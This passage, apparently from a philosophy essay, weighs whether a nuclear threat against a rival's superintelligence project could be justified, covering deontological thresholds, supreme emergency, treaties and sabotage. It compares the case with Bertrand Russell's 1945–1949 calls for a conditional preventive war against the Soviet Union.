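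Uncertainty is the harder problem. If the threshold were a million expected deaths, a one in 8,000 chance of human extinction would reach it. Governments could then set aside the ban on killing innocent people whenever they feared a new virus or an unfamiliar technology. To avoid this, a threshold deontologist would have to require that the disaster be both likely and enormous. A president who accepted the median estimate of 5 per cent would then have a weak case, while one who agreed with Yudkowsky would have a strong one.

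In Moore's example, killing the innocent person prevents the war, whereas retaliating against Shanghai would prevent nothing. Threshold deontology might therefore allow the president to intend to retaliate but never to do it, which is something like Kavka's conclusion. The threshold then has to be high enough that the harm averted outweighs the risk that she would actually commit the massacre.

Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency applies the same idea to governments at war. It allows a government to attack noncombatants only if it faces a danger that is both imminent and exceptional, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people, and has no other way to avert it. Walzer thought that Britain might have met these conditions when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and its bombers were its only effective weapon. Britain no longer met them after the Soviet Union and the United States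 had joined the war, but it did most of its bombing of German cities after that. Walzer also thought that leaders who rightly attacked noncombatants in such an emergency were still guilty of killing innocent people.

Extinction is certainly an exceptional danger, but it is harder to say when it becomes imminent. Walzer accepted nuclear deterrence on the grounds that supreme emergency had become permanent, and a president who feared AI could say the same for as long as anyone had the computers to build it. If the emergency is permanent, however, the doctrine loses much of what made it restrictive. The British bombing was also meant to help defeat Germany while there was still time, so the doctrine might support a disabling strike on a nearly finished project, even one that killed many people nearby, but not retaliation afterwards.

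Absolutists refuse to make any exception, and critics say they would let everyone die to avoid doing wrong themselves. An absolutist can answer that the president is responsible for what she does to the people of Shanghai in a way that she is not responsible for what a Chinese laboratory does to the world. Thomas Nagel, who took absolutism seriously in *War and Massacre* (1972), suggested that the world might leave a person with no honourable choice. A president who refused to make the threat could still negotiate, impose sanctions, sabotage the project, or bomb the machines if the attack satisfied the usual rules.

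Grisez could accept Soviet domination as a consequence of his principle because many people would have survived it. Absolutism is harder to accept if the people the president refuses to threaten would die in an AI catastrophe anyway. But this counts against absolutism only if the threat would probably save them, and there is little evidence that it would.

### Would nothing milder do?

The worked example compares the threat with doing nothing, which makes the threat look better than it should. A president ought to compare it with the best alternative. Suppose diplomacy and sabotage together would lower the chance that China went ahead from 80 to 50 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. The threat would then save more lives than this alternative only if p was above about 57 per cent.

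The most obvious alternative to the threat is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track advanced chips. The proposal calls for all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate globally, but even by the paper's account, the political will for this does not yet exist.

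That could change. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work in national security. Its paper *Safety Takes a Back Seat* found that 61 per cent of them put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. If those answers reflect their views, some of them might accept limits on their own country's projects.

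A defender of the threat may reply that treaties need enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that wary rivals would probably reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They suggest checking the location of AI chips and using AI to help inspect data centres, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept these measures. MIRI points out that this is partly circular, since a state may need the inspections to know when to carry out the sabotage. It suggests that states might have to threaten other assets to obtain inspections, but calls this unprecedented and notes that other countries would have reason to resist such blackmail.

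A nuclear threat would face the same difficulty, and a mistake would be far more terrible than sabotaging the wrong computers.

Delaney's review for IAPS suggests negotiation as a more promising approach. A country worried enough to sabotage its rival's AI would probably also be willing to limit its own, and offering to do so would make the rival more willing to negotiate. The review also recommends that states favouring mutual sabotage build their data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps would make a disabling strike easier to justify and leave less reason to threaten a city.

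Sabotage may only delay a determined rival, but a delay can be valuable if it gives governments time to reach an agreement or researchers time to make AI safer. A defender could say that the president should keep the nuclear threat as a last resort. But if she could still attack the project at that point, disabling it would do more good than destroying a city. She would need to threaten Shanghai only if she knew enough about the project to be sure it was dangerous but had no other way to stop it. That could happen if, for example, China had moved its computers deep underground, but this is a much narrower case than the argument suggests.

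### If the fear is domination

Governments may be more afraid that a rival will dominate them with AI than that AI will kill everyone. The argument from extinction does not easily apply to this fear. In the original example, even if China were certain to dominate the world with its superintelligence, the threat would be worthwhile only if that domination were as bad as about 2.65 billion deaths.

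Some people would say that a rival's victory in the race to AGI could be a supreme emergency, a concept Walzer developed in response to the prospect of Nazi rule. A tyranny with superintelligent police might last for centuries, and nobody could overthrow it. But a victorious rival might be much less cruel than the Nazis, and people who survived its victory might still hope to recover their freedom. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether winning the race would allow complete domination.

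The paper separates the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that the country's victory would be better for the world. The same distinction applies to threats. To justify a nuclear threat, an American president would have to show that preventing Chinese domination was good for the world and not only for her own country.

### If every nuclear state reasoned this way

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and any of them could use the same argument. Suppose the Chinese government announced that it would destroy San Francisco if an American company completed a superintelligence. Its leaders might sincerely believe that the system would kill everyone, and they could cite American and Canadian scientists who agreed. Most Americans would still think the threat monstrous, but an American who accepts the argument has to accept it from the Chinese government too.

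The danger also grows with each threat. If all nine countries made one, and each threat independently carried the 2 per cent chance of accidental war used in the example, the chance of at least one such war would be about 17 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers of a race, because states that expect a rival to gain decisive power have a reason to attack first. Nuclear ultimatums from several governments would increase that danger.

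A defender can reply that a principle is not false just because people might misuse it. Someone is allowed to shoot in self-defence even though others will falsely claim self-defence. Similarly, a president with excellent evidence could be justified in making the threat even if less careful governments copied her. Such copying might even help, since a company would hesitate to build superintelligence if every nuclear power had promised to punish its country.

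But courts can examine a claim of self-defence afterwards, and any review of nuclear retaliation would come too late for the people it killed. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised a similar worry about supreme emergency. If states may kill the innocent when they think their survival is at stake, he saw no good reason to deny other groups the same excuse, and he thought it safer to reject the exception altogether. A president who makes the threat would also help make such threats normal, so she has to consider the governments that will follow her example, including those that respond to a harmless project or use the fear of extinction as a pretext.

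## A historical comparison: Bertrand Russell and the Soviet bomb

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, better remembered as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, once wanted the United States to threaten war to stop the Soviet Union from building them. From 1945 until 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell argued that it should use this advantage to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. If the Soviet Union refused, he argued, the West should go to war.

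From 1946 Russell usually had in mind the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations that the Soviet Union rejected. It would have put atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working.

### What Russell said

On 1 September 1945, less than a month after Hiroshima, Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire by means of the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this. Seven weeks later, in the magazine Cavalcade, he advocated something close to it. He proposed that a new confederation of nations invite the Soviet Union to join and give it time to think. If it still refused, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult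 to find".

Russell made his clearest statement in December 1947, in a speech to the Royal Empire Society. He said that a strong enough alliance could offer Russia membership on the alliance's terms and tell it that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that Russia would give in.

This confidence did not last. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in March Russell repeated his proposal but offered "no opinion" on whether the Russians would comply. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think they would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but thought it would be worthwhile anyway.

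In November 1948 Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. He recommended strengthening the Western alliance, but afterwards someone asked about Britain's chances in another war. Russell answered that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, there were three alternatives: war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He said the choice seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he wanted immediate war, which he denied. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became chancellor of the exchequer, also remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten Russell's condition that Russia persist in its aggressive policy.

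### His reasons

Russell expected the American monopoly to end soon. He told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Russians would probably have a bomb within a few years. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, notes that many people at the time accepted an American general's prediction that the Russians would not have one before 1965.

Russell also thought that once both sides had the bomb, they would sooner or later fight a war that would destroy civilization, unless a world government prevented it. He reasoned that a short war while only one side had the bomb would be much less terrible, and therefore better if those were the only alternatives.

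But he hoped to avoid even that, because he thought the threat would probably succeed. Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, considers this a reasonable expectation. The Second World War had devastated the Soviet Union, its army was sending soldiers home, and everybody had seen what the bomb did to Japan. Russell was also thinking of Hitler, having supported appeasement in the 1930s and later come to believe that it only encouraged further demands.

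Russell's argument had a serious factual weakness. According to Lackey, the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. An official study the next year concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey thinks the war Russell was willing to risk would have massacred innocent Russians and ended with the Soviet Union occupying Western Europe.

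The size of the American stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known this. But when someone at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he said that "some people who knew" had told him so, which was a poor basis for risking a war.

### Did he advocate war, or only the threat of it?

In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), the American philosopher Ray Perkins distinguishes three positions: that the West should attack now, that it should attack unless the Soviet Union accepts controls, with acceptance likely, and that it should attack unless the Soviet Union accepts controls, with refusal likely. Perkins finds that Russell never advocated an attack without an ultimatum. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly advocated an ultimatum that he expected to work. The letter to Marseille is the only place where he favoured one that he expected to fail, which Perkins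 considers morally equivalent to advocating war.

David Blitz, another American philosopher, goes further in Russell's defence. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (2002) argues that Russell publicly advocated only a threat, meant to prevent war. Blitz compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks the court for a death sentence wants an execution.

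Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War* (2002), replied that this makes the proposal sound too mild, because a Soviet refusal would have led to war, not just another threat. Blitz, in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, answered that a government should decide again before going to war, since circumstances may have changed. This is sensible, but it is not what Russell told the Royal Empire Society. A rival who knew about the second decision would also have less reason to give way.

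Lackey thinks the odds of compliance don't affect how wicked the intention is. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996), he imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. Lackey argues that the killer's belief that he has only a 5 per cent chance of meeting one doesn't make him any less wicked. Perkins responds with a killer who thinks the chance is 95 per cent, and who seems worse because he fully expects to kill.

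Lackey and Perkins are both partly right. Lackey's example of a killer shows that long odds do not make a murderous intention innocent, and Perkins's example shows that accepting a large risk of murder is worse than accepting a small one. Lackey adds that the actual odds matter more than what a person believes they are, and that people have a duty to find out what they can before relying on such beliefs. Russell knew very little about how Stalin would respond to an ultimatum.

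### "Prepared to have your bluff called"

On 4 March 1959 John Freeman interviewed Russell for the BBC and asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell replied. He said he had wanted to put great pressure on the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought war might be necessary if they continued to refuse. Freeman asked whether he would have been prepared to use atomic weapons on them in that case. "I should," Russell said. He said he had hoped they would give way, "but you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

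Despite the word "bluff", Russell was describing a sincere threat. He could not carry it out himself, but he wanted Western governments to have a real conditional intention to go to war. Whether that intention was wrong under the Wrongful Intentions Principle depends on whether the war would have been wrong. Russell thought the war would be justified, so he did not face Kavka's paradox, in which a leader knows she ought not to do what she threatens.

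Russell's threat also differed from a threat to destroy Shanghai after China had completed a superintelligence. If the threat failed, the war itself was supposed to prevent a Soviet bomb, because a defeated Soviet Union could not build one. In that respect the war was more like a disabling strike. But as Lackey points out, being ready to carry out the threat meant being ready to do to Moscow and Leningrad what the United States had done to Hiroshima. Anyone who accepts the rule of discrimination would have to condemn that, however short the war.

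Russell's argument also gave him no reason to back down if the threat failed. If a small war now is better than a large one later, a refusal is a reason to start the small war. Five months after telling the Royal Empire Society that Russia would probably acquiesce, he told Marseille that it would not and that war was still worthwhile. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than nuclear war could likewise argue for war after China rejected an ultimatum. Russell was more careful in public, where for most of 1948 he stopped calling for an ultimatum.

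### How he later described it

Many people on the left were slow to forgive Russell for his statements on preventive war. According to Andrew Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn them. In his Nobel lecture two weeks later, Russell joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day with mechanical sharks.

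In 1951 Russell openly admitted that he had once hoped to move the Russians by threats. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". His denial was accurate if he meant a war without an ultimatum. But after Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell began to say that he had forgotten recommending such a policy. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he wrote that he had suggested the threat casually in 1948, and defended himself chiefly by saying he had thought Russia very likely to yield.

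The record does not support Russell's account. He had recommended the threat repeatedly since 1945, and he wrote to Marseille that Russia would not yield. Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, wanted to draw attention away from the harshness of that letter. Blitz thinks Russell became confused after years of answering the same accusation. Perkins's explanation fits the mistakes somewhat better, since they made the letter look milder than it was.

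### What happened instead

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, before the West knew about the test, The New Leader published an article in which Russell urged the West to insist on international control while it could, "even to the point of war, if necessary".

Russell gave up the idea as the Soviet arsenal grew. By 1954 he was saying that people who still advocated war were living in "a fool's paradise". In July 1955 he presented a statement against nuclear war that Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had also signed (Blitz 2000).

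There has been no nuclear war since. This is evidence against Russell's belief that one was almost certain, but it does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the world would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without one. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 46 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure but only weak evidence against the lower one. Perkins himself attributes the world's escape to "no small amount of good luck".

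Even if the risk was high, the ultimatum might have been worse. It could have started a war in 1948 that the West was not ready to win, and that war might not have prevented another one later. Russell also gave too little weight to the possibility that the two sides would arm themselves and live with each other, which is roughly what happened for the next forty years. In an April 1948 article, he had listed a stable division of the world as the outcome he most wanted, but he thought it unlikely.

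Other people at the time proposed less dangerous policies. Einstein wanted to invite the Russians into a world government and, if they refused, to set it up without them but let them join later. The American diplomat George Kennan recommended patient containment. He warned that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where backing down would be too damaging, even if it saw that it should. Blitz acknowledges that Russell does not seem to have engaged with Kennan's argument.

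### How far the AI case resembles it

The case for threatening China is in one respect stronger than Russell's case for threatening the Soviet Union. Somebody has to decide to use an atomic bomb, and fear of retaliation can deter them. It might not deter an uncontrolled superintelligence, so there might be no equivalent of the Cold War's long, uneasy peace. Such a peace is easier to imagine if the fear is only that China will dominate its rivals, since they would still have their nuclear weapons.

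However, Russell had better evidence of the danger, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. Humanity's survival so far is no evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

Russell knew roughly how much time he had but still missed the deadline by five days. The West soon learned of the Soviet test from its radioactive debris. A president would have no comparable sign that a superintelligence was complete, so she might miss her deadline without knowing it.

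It is hard to say which government would be more likely to comply. Russell was asking a secretive dictatorship to admit inspectors and give up its right to make war. A government told to stop training one kind of AI system would be giving up less, though its compliance would be harder to verify. Russell's demand was fairer than it would be for an American president to tell China to stop while American companies carried on. The Baruch Plan would have taken bombs away from the United States too, and Russell recognised that his confederation would require Americans to surrender some sovereignty.

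Stalin responded to the proof of American power at Hiroshima by speeding up the Soviet bomb project. A nuclear ultimatum over AI might similarly lead China to speed up its AI development.

The greatest difference is the rival's power to retaliate. In 1948 the Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe, but it had no atomic bomb, whereas China and Russia can now destroy many American cities with nuclear weapons. Russell's argument depended on only one side having such weapons, and he wrote in his autobiography that Russia was no longer likely to yield once it had a considerable fleet of nuclear bombers. By his own reasoning, he would have opposed a nuclear ultimatum to China today. His argument would apply better to a country with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf, but conventional force or sanctions would probably be enough to stop such a country.

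The dispute over a Russian data centre is closer to the game of "Chicken", in which two young men drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this game in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), and he thought both drivers were to blame for playing. An alliance that vowed to bomb the data centre and a Russia that vowed to answer with nuclear weapons would each be counting on the other to back down.

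Lackey objects that a country sometimes has to play chicken even if it doesn't want to. Yudkowsky could say the same of the alliance, since he thinks everyone would die if it backed down. But a Russian government that thought its AI system was safe might expect the alliance to back down first.
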